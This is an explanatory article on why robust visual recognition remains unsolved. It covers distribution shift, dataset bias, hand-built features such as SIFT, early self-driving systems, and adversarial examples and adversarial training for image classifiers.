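# Robust Visual Recognition: Why It Remains an Open Problem in Computer Vision

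## What robust vision means

Computer vision is the field of computer science that builds programs to extract information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows, where they are and how they are moving. A vision system is robust if it stays accurate when its images differ from its training data in lighting, weather, viewpoint, background or the objects themselves. Researchers have pursued robust vision since the 1960s, though people manage it with little effort. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) starts from the observation that snow, blur and pixelation rarely confuse people, and shows that the neural networks it tested made many more errors under such changes.

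"Robustness" has no settled meaning in computer vision. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) searched the literature from 2012 to mid-2021 and found researchers using the word for plain accuracy on held-out images, accuracy on altered images, transfer between domains and resistance to deliberate attack. The review treats robustness as a relative measure that depends on the change to the image and on how the result is scored. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) gives a definition that covers nearly all of these uses: a robust network generalises to new data and withstands transformations, noise, errors and attacks. It then splits this definition into separate requirements, which is more useful because a model can meet one and fail another.

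Drenkow and colleagues reported that accuracy was often as much as 30 to 40 per cent lower on naturally degraded images than on clean ones. Newer systems still have this problem. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) reports that in a 2025 robot perception competition, systems with high accuracy on familiar data became noticeably less reliable when sensors degraded, the viewpoint moved or the robot carrying the sensors changed.

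### Why an image does not determine the scene

A camera pixel records how much light reaches it from one direction. That amount depends on how much light falls on a surface and on the surface's reflectance, the share of that light it sends back. A dark surface with a reflectance of 0.2 under 100 units of light sends back 20 units, and so does a pale surface with a reflectance of 0.8 under 25 units. The two pixels are identical, so a pixel alone can't show which surface produced it.

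For matte surfaces under one distant lamp, Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, write this as

$$I(x,y) = r(x,y)\,s(x,y), \qquad s(x,y) = \lambda\,N(x,y)\cdot L$$

Here $I$ is the brightness at a point in the image, $r$ the reflectance and $s$ the shading. The shading depends on the strength of the lamp $\lambda$, the direction $N$ the surface faces and the direction $L$ of the light. A vision system has only $I$ and must recover the rest, but no calculation can undo the multiplication without assumptions about what the world is usually like. Kersten (1997), in *Inverse 3-D graphics*, compares image formation to a generally irreversible encryption. Vision scientists call the task of working back from image to scene "inverse optics".

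Adelson and Pentland use a theatre workshop to illustrate how vision chooses among scenes that would produce the same image. A customer wants a set that looks like a certain picture of grey parallelograms. The painter can paint the whole pattern on flat metal for $193. The lighting designer can project it with nine custom spotlights for $278. The sheet-metal worker can bend plain metal into odd shapes that give the right greys from a single viewpoint, for $155. A supervisor can combine their skills, painting a few stripes and folding the sheet into a zigzag, for $47. All four sets produce the same image, and people who look at it see the zigzag. The prices stand for how unlikely each ingredient is, so the cheapest set is the most probable explanation. Adelson and Pentland admit that they picked the prices to make the story come out right. For a real system, someone has to find out how likely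 each ingredient is.

Barron and Malik (2020), in *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading*, learn some regularities of the physical world from data. Their program searches for the combination of reflectance $R$, shape $Z$ and lighting $L$ that reproduces the image exactly and has the highest value of $P(R)\,P(Z)\,P(L)$. The three probabilities express these regularities: most surfaces curve gently, most objects have only a few colours, and some patterns of light are far more common than others.

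Any such assumption works for some scenes but causes errors in others. The retinex models of the 1970s attributed gradual changes in brightness to lighting and sharp ones to paint, which works for a flat sheet of grey patches. But a crease in a folded sheet also makes a sharp edge, and Adelson and Pentland point out that a retinex model will treat the crease as paint. Today's networks acquire most of their assumptions from training images instead of from a programmer, but an assumption that fits those images may still fail in new scenes. Much of the work on robustness concerns nuisance variation, which is change in an image, such as in lighting or viewpoint, that leaves the right answer unchanged.

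### Training images and test images

Vision systems perform several tasks. Classification gives one label to a whole image, which typically shows a single object against a limited background. Detection draws a box around each object of the wanted kinds, usually in an image with far more background (Yuille and Liu, *Deep Nets*, 2018). Segmentation labels every pixel, for instance as road, kerb or sky, which gives outlines rather than boxes. Tracking follows each object across video frames and identifies it as the same object, so a program can estimate its speed and direction.

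To train a classifier $f$, engineers collect images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and adjust the classifier's parameters to make its average loss small, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows with the error:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) traces many of the successes of machine learning to this recipe. Engineers then measure accuracy on test images that they kept out of training. The score is a fair forecast of accuracy in use only if the training images, the test images and the images in use are all drawn independently from the same distribution, a source that produces each sort of image with a fixed frequency. Statisticians call this condition "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed, and engineers also call it the closed-world assumption. Developers often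 take it for granted, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) notes. Splitting one collection of photographs at random satisfies the condition for the training and test images, but nobody can ensure that it holds for images from outside the collection.

Yuille and Liu describe an experiment in which researchers used a computer-generated room to vary one thing at a time. They placed a sofa in the room, moved the virtual camera and ran a widely used detector, Faster-RCNN. With the camera on one side at an elevation of 30 degrees, the detector's average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, was 1.000. At 60 degrees on the same side, it was 0.100. Yuille and Liu suggest that perhaps the training photographs favoured particular viewpoints. They also argue more generally that the set of possible images is infinite, so no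 dataset represents it, and that what a dataset leaves out may matter most. For example, they note that datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain babies sitting in the road.

An average can hide such gaps even when the test images are representative. If snow appears in 1 per cent of images, and a classifier is right on 98 per cent of the clear ones and 40 per cent of the snowy ones, its overall accuracy is 97.4 per cent, only about half a point below its accuracy in clear weather.

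### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training images and those of the images met in use. In symbols, $P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ its label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found six other names for the idea and proposed common definitions that divide shifts into three categories. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses nearly the same three. The joint probability can be written as $P(y\mid x)\,P(x)$ or as $P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$, and the categories differ in which factor changes.

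Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of images, while $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change at night, but the model had few similar images to learn from.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each class is, $P(y)$, while the appearance of each class stays the same. An example would be using a detector in Copenhagen after training it in a city with few bicycles. When a distant blur could be a cyclist or a pedestrian, the best guess depends on how common each is, and a model that learned the old frequencies will guess "pedestrian" too often.

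In concept shift, the link $P(y\mid x)$ changes, so the same picture calls for a different label. For example, one team of annotators may count a person on an electric scooter as a pedestrian, while another counts the same person as a cyclist. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest kind that anyone had yet tackled. They thought that changes in $P(x)$ and $P(y\mid x)$ together were impossible to solve at the time. Robots nonetheless tend to meet mixed shifts, and the organisers of the RoboSense competition describe the shifts in their tests as compound.

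It can be hard to tell whether an unusual image reflects a distribution shift. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of a classifier for street signs in one region. A snowstorm there is a rare event within the same distribution, whereas moving the classifier to a country with different signs and another language changes the distribution. The distinction is sound, but a model trained without images of snow is equally unprepared for it either way, and researchers often use "distribution shift" for both cases. They call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything expected from the training data.

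### Average and worst-case accuracy

Three different quantities go by the name of accuracy. Ordinary accuracy is the probability of a right answer on an image from the usual distribution $D$:

$$A_{\text{usual}}(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)=y\,]$$

Accuracy under shift is the same probability for the distribution $D'$ that the system meets in use:

$$A_{\text{shift}}(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D'}\,[\,f(x)=y\,]$$

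Hendrycks and Dietterich study shifts that consist of corruptions, which are untargeted degradations such as noise, blur or fog. They average accuracy over corruptions $c$, weighting each by how often it occurs, which gives $\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)\big]$.

Worst-case accuracy starts from a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes, for example all those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount. An image counts as a success only if the answer stays right under every one of them:

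$$A_{\text{worst}}(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,]$$

Worst-case accuracy, $A_{\text{worst}}$, is the standard for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail. Robey and colleagues write it as a loss. They find the largest loss that any allowed change can cause for each image, then average over images. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, this average equals $1-A_{\text{worst}}$. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum outside the probability, $\min_{\delta} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, which taken literally selects one change for the entire test set. Choosing the worst change separately for each image is a stricter test.

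Average and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose there are 100 allowed changes to each image, all equally common in use, and a classifier errs on exactly one of them for every image. Its average accuracy over the changes is 99 per cent, and its worst-case accuracy is zero. Robey and colleagues propose an intermediate standard that tolerates errors on a share $\rho$ of the changes. With $\rho$ at 1 per cent, the same classifier scores 100 per cent. The right measure depends on whether someone is searching for the changes that cause errors.

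In measurements, too, a network with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower accuracy under shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks on 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each, and expressed the errors relative to those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, which they set at 100. VGG-19 made fewer errors than ResNet-18 on clean photographs, 27.6 per cent against 30.2, but did worse on corrupted ones, with a score of 88.9 against 84.7. SqueezeNet narrowly beat AlexNet on clean images but did worse on corrupted ones, with a score of 104.4.

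The size of the drop in accuracy is not enough to judge a model, because a useless classifier that answers "car" to every image loses no accuracy under any corruption that leaves the true labels unchanged. A single average also does not show how a model performs at each strength of a change. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually increases the strength of each change, for instance by making a photograph look more like a painting or a cartoon, and for some changes the ranking of the models shifts as it does so.

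### Detecting an unreliable input

A car that cannot see well enough can still slow down or stop, provided that it detects the problem. This is a further demand on a vision system, and none of the three accuracies measures it. The simplest mechanism uses the probabilities that a classifier attaches to its labels. The system accepts an answer if the highest probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise rejects it. The dangerous quantity is then the share of accepted errors,

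$$E_\tau = P\,[\,f(x)\neq y \ \text{ and the system accepts } f(x)\,]$$

A system could bring this to zero by rejecting everything, so one also has to count the correct answers that it throws away.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, give an example with two images and a system that accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.8. Before the images are changed, the classifier is right about both, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so the system accepts the first answer and rejects the second. After the change, one answer is right with a probability of 0.6 and the other is wrong with a probability of 0.8. Overall accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent, and accuracy among accepted answers falls from 100 per cent to zero, because the only accepted answer is now wrong. These totals don't show whether the image accepted before the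 change is now misclassified, or is still classified correctly but with a probability below the threshold. Only a record of each image's results before and after the change can show which happened.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well confidence on a clean image predicts later failure, using 44 classifiers and photographs that other researchers had recaptured from a screen or a print. The fifth of the images with the lowest clean confidence contained 58 per cent of the failures under mild screen recapture and 36 per cent under mild print recapture. A random fifth would contain about 20 per cent, so confidence helps predict failure but misses many cases. Ranking images by the average probability of the true label under synthetic corruptions raised the figures to 67 and 45 per cent. That ranking requires the true label, so engineers can use it to choose what to test but not to detect likely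 failures on the road.

For a driving system, engineers first specify the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which the system is meant to work. Safety claims hold only inside this domain. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector for the European market to show why checking the domain's limits is not enough. That check would catch a Chinese sign, which lies outside the domain, but it would miss two problems inside it. The model may have had too few examples of a rare European sign to learn it. It may also fail to learn another sign because the settings that gave the best overall training score happened to work poorly for that sign. Detecting these two problems requires monitoring the model itself.

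### The stages of a driving system

Hodge and colleagues divide an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. A camera measures the brightness and colour of light from each direction but does not measure distance directly. Radar uses radio waves and lidar uses laser pulses, and both measure distance from the returning signal. Radar also measures relative speed, and lidar outlines shapes more finely. Because bad weather affects each sensor differently, many systems use sensor fusion, which combines their data into one estimate of the scene.

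In the understanding stage, perception software uses detection, segmentation and tracking to turn sensor data into objects, lanes and free space. The deciding stage includes prediction, which estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, and planning, which chooses a path and a speed. Controllers then carry out the plan through the steering, motor and brakes.

When a cyclist crosses a dark road in front of such a car, several stages can fail. Sensing fails if mud covers the lens. Perception fails if the image is clear enough but the detector misses the cyclist, or if the detector finds her but the tracker treats her as a new object every few frames, which leaves no history for predicting her speed. Even if perception works, the system may wrongly predict that she will stop at the kerb, or the planner may brake too late despite a correct prediction. Early errors are hard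 to correct later because the planner works from the objects that perception reports. If the cyclist is missing from that list, the planner will plan a path straight through her.

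## Hand-built vision and the first signs of dataset bias, 1966 to 2011

### The Summer Vision Project

Early researchers tried to make vision work by writing down what objects look like. The best-known attempt began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a plan for the artificial intelligence group's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs would divide a picture from an electronic camera into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and then name the objects by matching these descriptions with a list of known ones. The description of a cylinder, for example, included a face bounded by two parallel straight lines and two curves.

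The group's goal for July was to analyse non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces against a plain background. In August it would move on to cigarette packets with writing on them, then to tools and cups. The plan therefore left out most nuisance variation at first and added it back in stages.

The project has since become a legend, told in the webcomic xkcd's *Tasks*, in which Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, asked a couple of undergraduates to make a computer identify the objects in a scene by the end of the summer. In fact, Papert wrote the memo, and it divides the work among eleven people. Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, recalls Minsky telling a class that the group was "not so naïve" and that the memo described one specific early project. This account is second-hand, and Minsky had a reputation to defend, but the simple objects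 chosen for July support it. The plans for August were more optimistic. Two years later, Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968) treated it as an achievement that a computer with a camera and a mechanical arm could recognise blocks on a table and stack them.

Turk also points out that computer vision began before the memo. He prefers to date it from Larry Roberts's 1963 MIT doctoral thesis on recognising three-dimensional solids.

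In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, explained why people keep underestimating the problem. People notice the effort of playing chess or proving a theorem, but most of their visual processing is unconscious, so it feels easy. Malik thinks this excuses the pioneers but not today's researchers, who fall for what he calls the "fallacy of the successful first step". In many vision problems, he said, it takes a minute to get 50 per cent of a solution, a day to get 90 per cent and perhaps five years to get 99 per cent, while 99.99 per cent may not come in a lifetime. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why early demonstrations mislead, since going from 99 to 99.99 per cent means removing 99 of every 100 remaining errors. An image search engine can do without that last step, but Malik doubted that a fully self-driving car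 could.

### Features designed for invariance

By the 1990s many researchers had stopped trying to describe whole objects and were looking for small patches that a program could find again in another photograph. They aimed for invariance, meaning that a measurement stays the same when the image changes in a particular way. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) fully describes a widely used method, the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT).

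SIFT first looks for distinctive points at many sizes. It blurs the image $I$ by different amounts $\sigma$ and subtracts each blurred copy from the next one:

$$D(x,y,\sigma) = L(x,y,k\sigma) - L(x,y,\sigma)$$

Here $L(x,y,\sigma)$ is the image after blurring by $\sigma$, and $k$ is the fixed ratio between one amount of blur and the next. The difference $D$ is large where the image has a blob of about the size of the blur. SIFT compares the value of $D$ at each point with its eight neighbours at the same blur and the nine nearest points at each of the blur levels directly above and below. A point where $D$ is higher than at all 26, or lower than at all 26, is a scale-space extremum, and SIFT keeps it as a keypoint unless it has low contrast or lies along an edge. If the camera moves closer and a blob doubles in width, the extremum appears at twice the blur. SIFT then measures a patch twice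 as wide, so the patch covers the same part of the object as before.

The second step deals with rotation. At each pixel near the keypoint, SIFT computes the gradient, which is the direction and rate of the steepest change in brightness. It counts these directions in a histogram, giving strong gradients more weight, and takes the peak as the patch's dominant orientation. SIFT measures all later directions relative to this one. Rotating the photograph by 30 degrees rotates the dominant orientation by the same amount, so the relative directions stay the same.

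Finally, SIFT divides the patch into a four-by-four grid and makes a histogram of eight gradient directions in each cell. The resulting 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers are the patch's descriptor. An edge can shift slightly within a cell with little effect on the histogram, so the descriptor tolerates small distortions. To recognise an object, a program compares the descriptors in a new image with those in a database and looks for several matches that agree on the object's position, size and orientation.

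The descriptor also tolerates simple changes in light. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the gradients unchanged because they depend only on differences between pixels. Doubling every pixel doubles the gradients, but SIFT cancels this by rescaling the 128 numbers to a fixed overall length. Moving the lamp is harder to handle because the shading changes unevenly across a curved surface and shadows create new edges. Lowe therefore claims invariance only for scale and rotation, and reliable matching across a substantial range of slant, viewpoint changes, noise and lighting. A large turn of the object can hide the matching patches altogether, and a smooth white wall has few keypoints to match.

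SIFT works best for finding the same object again, such as a particular book cover. It is less suited to recognising a category such as dogs, because a poodle and a German shepherd share few matching patches. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, recall that progress on categories was slow in the 1990s and early 2000s, when researchers relied on hand-designed templates of an object's essential features. A good template had to reflect a large variety of images, more than anyone could account for by hand.

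Li and her collaborators responded by collecting more data. Their dataset, ImageNet, held 15 million internet images in 21,841 categories, while the most popular object-recognition dataset when they started had only 20 categories. About 50,000 online workers labelled and checked the images between 2007 and 2009. Search engines tended to return pictures with the dog neatly centred, so the team also searched for phrases such as "German shepherd in the kitchen" and translated its queries into other languages. ImageNet later provided the training data for AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

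### The combinatorial argument

Even a very large collection of images can miss most of the ways a scene can vary. Suppose that a scene varies in ten ways, such as the camera's height, the direction of the light and the colour of the object, and that each factor has ten possible values. A test set of a million images would then cover at most one in 10,000 of the $10^{10}$, or ten billion, combinations. Invariant features reduce this number, but a system completely unaffected by scale and rotation would remove only two of the ten factors. That would leave 100 million combinations, still too many for the test set to cover.

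Yuille and Liu make the argument by describing a graphics program that draws a single object using 13 parameters, including camera position, lighting and texture. With 1,000 values for each parameter, it can produce $10^{39}$ different images. A person who takes in 30 images a second sees only about $10^{9}$ in a year. Real scenes have many objects, which can hide parts of one another. If an object has 20 parts and each can be visible or hidden, there are about a million patterns of occlusion. Yuille and Liu conclude that a representative dataset would have to be exponentially large, and that random samples can't properly train or test a system for scenes this varied.

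One reply is that real scenes are far from evenly spread over these combinations. Cars are usually on roads, and snow seldom falls on people in swimsuits. A random sample will contain mostly common scenes, and its accuracy can be a good estimate of average accuracy even if it misses nearly every combination. The standard error of a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent test images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

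This formula does not include the number of possible scenes. With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 95 per cent, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Yuille and Liu accept part of the reply. They expect deep networks to do very well on medical images, where the context varies little. The pancreas, for instance, always lies close to the duodenum.

The reply works for average accuracy, provided that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in use, but not for rare dangers. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 scenes has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a random test set of 10,000, yet a fleet of cars that encounters a million scenes a day will meet it about ten times a day. Yuille and Liu therefore want tests that search for the worst cases.

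A second reply is that a system need not see every combination if it can learn each factor separately. Ten factors with ten values each would then require about 100 tests instead of ten billion. This works only if the factors don't interact, and in the sofa experiment described earlier, they did. Raising the virtual camera made the detector fail almost completely when it viewed the sofa from one side, but from another side it lowered average precision only from 0.710 to 0.649. Tests that varied the camera's height only from the second side would have missed the failure. Yuille and Liu hope to separate the factors with models that build objects from parts.

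### Measuring the bias of datasets

The combinatorial argument implies that datasets will leave things out. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured how much this mattered in practice. They began with a game, "Name That Dataset", in which players guess which of twelve well-known collections an image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the game would be nearly impossible. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each collection and tested it on another 300 from each. It identified the right collection 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

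Some of this was predictable, since certain collections specialised in landscapes and others in single objects. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. The classifier still reached 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Among the cars whose dataset was easiest to identify, those from Caltech-101 tended to be shown from the side, many from ImageNet were racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view of those from LabelMe.

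They then tested whether these differences affected recognition. For each of six datasets, they trained a classifier to find images containing cars and tested it on all six. The scores are average precision, here out of 100. Classifiers averaged 53.4 on the dataset that had supplied their training images and 27.5 on the others. Car detectors fell from 72.4 to 44.8. Three of the six datasets show how uneven the car classification results were:

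| Training dataset | Score on its own test images | Average score on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 |

Programs trained on Caltech-101 scored highest when tested on images from their own dataset, but had some of the worst results on images from other datasets. Caltech-101 was easy partly because its backgrounds helped identify the objects. Yuille and Liu note that its fish were the only objects pictured against water, so a program could identify them without learning what a fish looks like.

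The drop for a single training set can mislead because some test sets are harder than others. Classifiers trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7 on ImageNet's own test images and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, mainly because Caltech-101 and MSRC were so easy. The overall fall from 53.4 to 27.5 doesn't have this problem, since each test set counts equally in both averages. Training and testing on the same dataset did not always give the best score. On PASCAL's car images, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 36.0, slightly ahead of the one trained on PASCAL at 35.2, while the other four scored between 16.3 and 24.9.

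Torralba and Efros suggest four causes of dataset bias. Selection bias comes from where people look for images, and capture bias from how photographers frame them. For example, a web search for mugs returned almost entirely mugs with the handle on the right. Label bias arises when annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". The fourth cause, negative set bias, concerns negative examples, the images that show a classifier what an object is not. If a dataset has no pictures of empty water, a classifier can learn to recognise boats by the water around them. When Torralba and Efros tested car detectors against negative examples pooled from all six datasets, scores fell by 16 to 20 per cent for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL. ImageNet's did not fall, which they attribute to its more varied negative examples.

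Torralba and Efros also estimated how much an image from one dataset is worth for training a detector that will be tested on another. If $n$ images from PASCAL train a detector as well as $n/\alpha$ images from LabelMe, then one LabelMe image is worth $\alpha$ PASCAL images. For car detection on the PASCAL test set, $\alpha$ was 0.26. Accuracy grew so slowly with data that even a modest gain could require ten times as many images. Improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples by that much would take about 50,000 examples from LabelMe. Torralba and Efros described the value of existing datasets for real-world use as "better than nothing, but not by much".

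The datasets may not be the only reason accuracy fell. Torralba and Efros used the standard hand-designed features of the time, and better algorithms might have lost less accuracy. They acknowledge that people learn to see in limited surroundings and still cope elsewhere. But they add that if a dataset shows only racing cars from behind, no reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

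### An early self-driving car

Self-driving cars had to deal with changing images as they moved. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Malik traced demonstrations of motorway driving to Ernst Dickmanns's work in Munich in the 1980s, followed by systems from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford. He considered driving in such restricted settings quite solvable. Stanford's car Stanley won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a US Defense Department-funded race for driverless vehicles through the Mojave Desert.

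Desert tracks changed colour from one stretch to the next, and the light changed during the day, so a fixed description of the road's colour would soon have been wrong. Stanley collected new training examples as it drove. Its laser scanners found a patch of ground just ahead that was flat enough to drive on. The software took the camera's pixels from that patch as samples of the road's current colour, then looked for similar colours beyond the lasers' range. It kept updating its colour model and gradually discarded old samples, so it could adapt when the road changed from grey gravel to brown dirt.

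The method assumed that the road ahead looked like the road nearby, and a dark shadow across the track could break that assumption. Stanley's engineers limited the harm by using the camera to control speed and the laser map to steer. When the camera couldn't find enough clear road in the distance, Stanley slowed down until its lasers could check the ground. Slowing down was a sensible precaution in a desert race, where the course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic.

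## Adversarial examples and the defences against them, from 2013

### AlexNet and the discovery of adversarial examples

After 2012, most vision researchers stopped designing features by hand and let neural networks learn them from labelled images. AlexNet, the convolutional neural network that won that year's ImageNet competition, passes an image through a stack of layers. Many of these layers slide small grids of numbers, called weights, across the previous layer's output. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and training then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

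By 2015 researchers claimed that their networks beat people on ImageNet. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept this claim and a similar one for face recognition, but point out the paradox that the networks separated the classes well even though almost every image was very close to one that the same network put in another class.

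Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had discovered this weakness in AlexNet and several other networks. They took an image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ give that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between black (0) and white (1). Backpropagation makes the search practical because it can calculate how the loss depends on each pixel as easily as on each weight. Szegedy and colleagues approximated the smallest change with a standard optimisation program. In one demonstration they altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.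 The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples.

Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. On a small network for handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Even when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

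The adversarial examples also transferred between networks. A digit-recognition network misclassified 20.3 per cent of the images altered to fool another with larger layers. A network trained on entirely different images also misclassified many of them, so the errors didn't depend on one training run. Transfer helps an attacker who can't inspect a network, because he can prepare images against a substitute.

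Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of image space that are too rare for a random test to hit, even though every image has one nearby. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a number drawn at random is almost never rational. Tanay and Griffin object that the comparison does not explain why training would produce such pockets.

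### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The most effective choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so the change is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The output becomes

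$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = w\cdot x + \epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is now the mean absolute weight. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, the shift is

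$$\tfrac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9$$

This can move the score from −3 to 2.9, which raises the probability of "cat" from about 5 to 95 per cent if the classifier uses the standard logistic formula to turn scores into probabilities. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, such changes typically shift the score by only $\frac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.015, while the attacker's change shifts it 388 times as far.

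Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. This suggested a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It needs one backpropagation pass to find how the loss $J$ depends on each pixel, given the weights $\theta$ and true label $y$, and then moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

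$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

On handwritten digits with $\epsilon=0.25$, a visible change that leaves the digits readable, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the images. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6 per cent, so a system that rejected only low-confidence answers would have accepted many of them.

Tanay and Griffin found the linear argument unconvincing because the ordinary output $w\cdot x$ can also grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so the relative effect of the attack need not increase. When they enlarged images of threes and sevens from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, the change per pixel required to make a linear classifier misclassify 99 per cent of them stayed at roughly 0.16. Enlarging a digit adds little new information, however, so this is weaker evidence about photographs whose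 extra pixels show finer detail. They also built two classes of image for which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples. One half of each image was random noise, and the other half was black for one class and white for the other. An attacker could change the classifier's answer only by changing the black or white half, which a person would also use to tell the classes apart.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the assumption that deep networks behave linearly near an image. It reports that a network's linear behaviour changes more often along the fast gradient direction than along a random one. The linear explanation is incomplete, but it still accounts for the weakness of random noise and helped researchers find a fast attack.

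Tanay and Griffin instead attribute adversarial examples to the angle of the boundary between classes. Suppose that images of two classes lie near $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and that their second coordinate never varies by more than 0.001. The boundary $x_1=0$ separates the classes and is 1 away from each point. The tilted boundary $x_1+100x_2=0$ separates them just as well but is only about 0.01 away, so a tiny change in the second coordinate crosses it. Ordinary test images never vary enough in that direction to expose the problem. In experiments with linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin reduced the tilt by penalising large weights more heavily.

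### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their fast attack to defend networks. In adversarial training, the network learns to correctly label adversarial examples that are generated against it throughout training. This cut the digit network's error rate under the fast attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise instead gave an error rate of 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise.

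A network trained against a weak attack may still fail against a better one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore began with the guarantee they wanted, which is a low loss under every allowed change. They wrote training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

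The inner maximum is the worst-case loss described earlier, which an attack tries to find by searching the allowed changes $\Delta$. Training carries out the outer minimisation by adjusting the weights to reduce that loss.

Nobody knows how to solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps:

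$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that it ended at similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. The result doesn't rule out a change that raises the loss much further but that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

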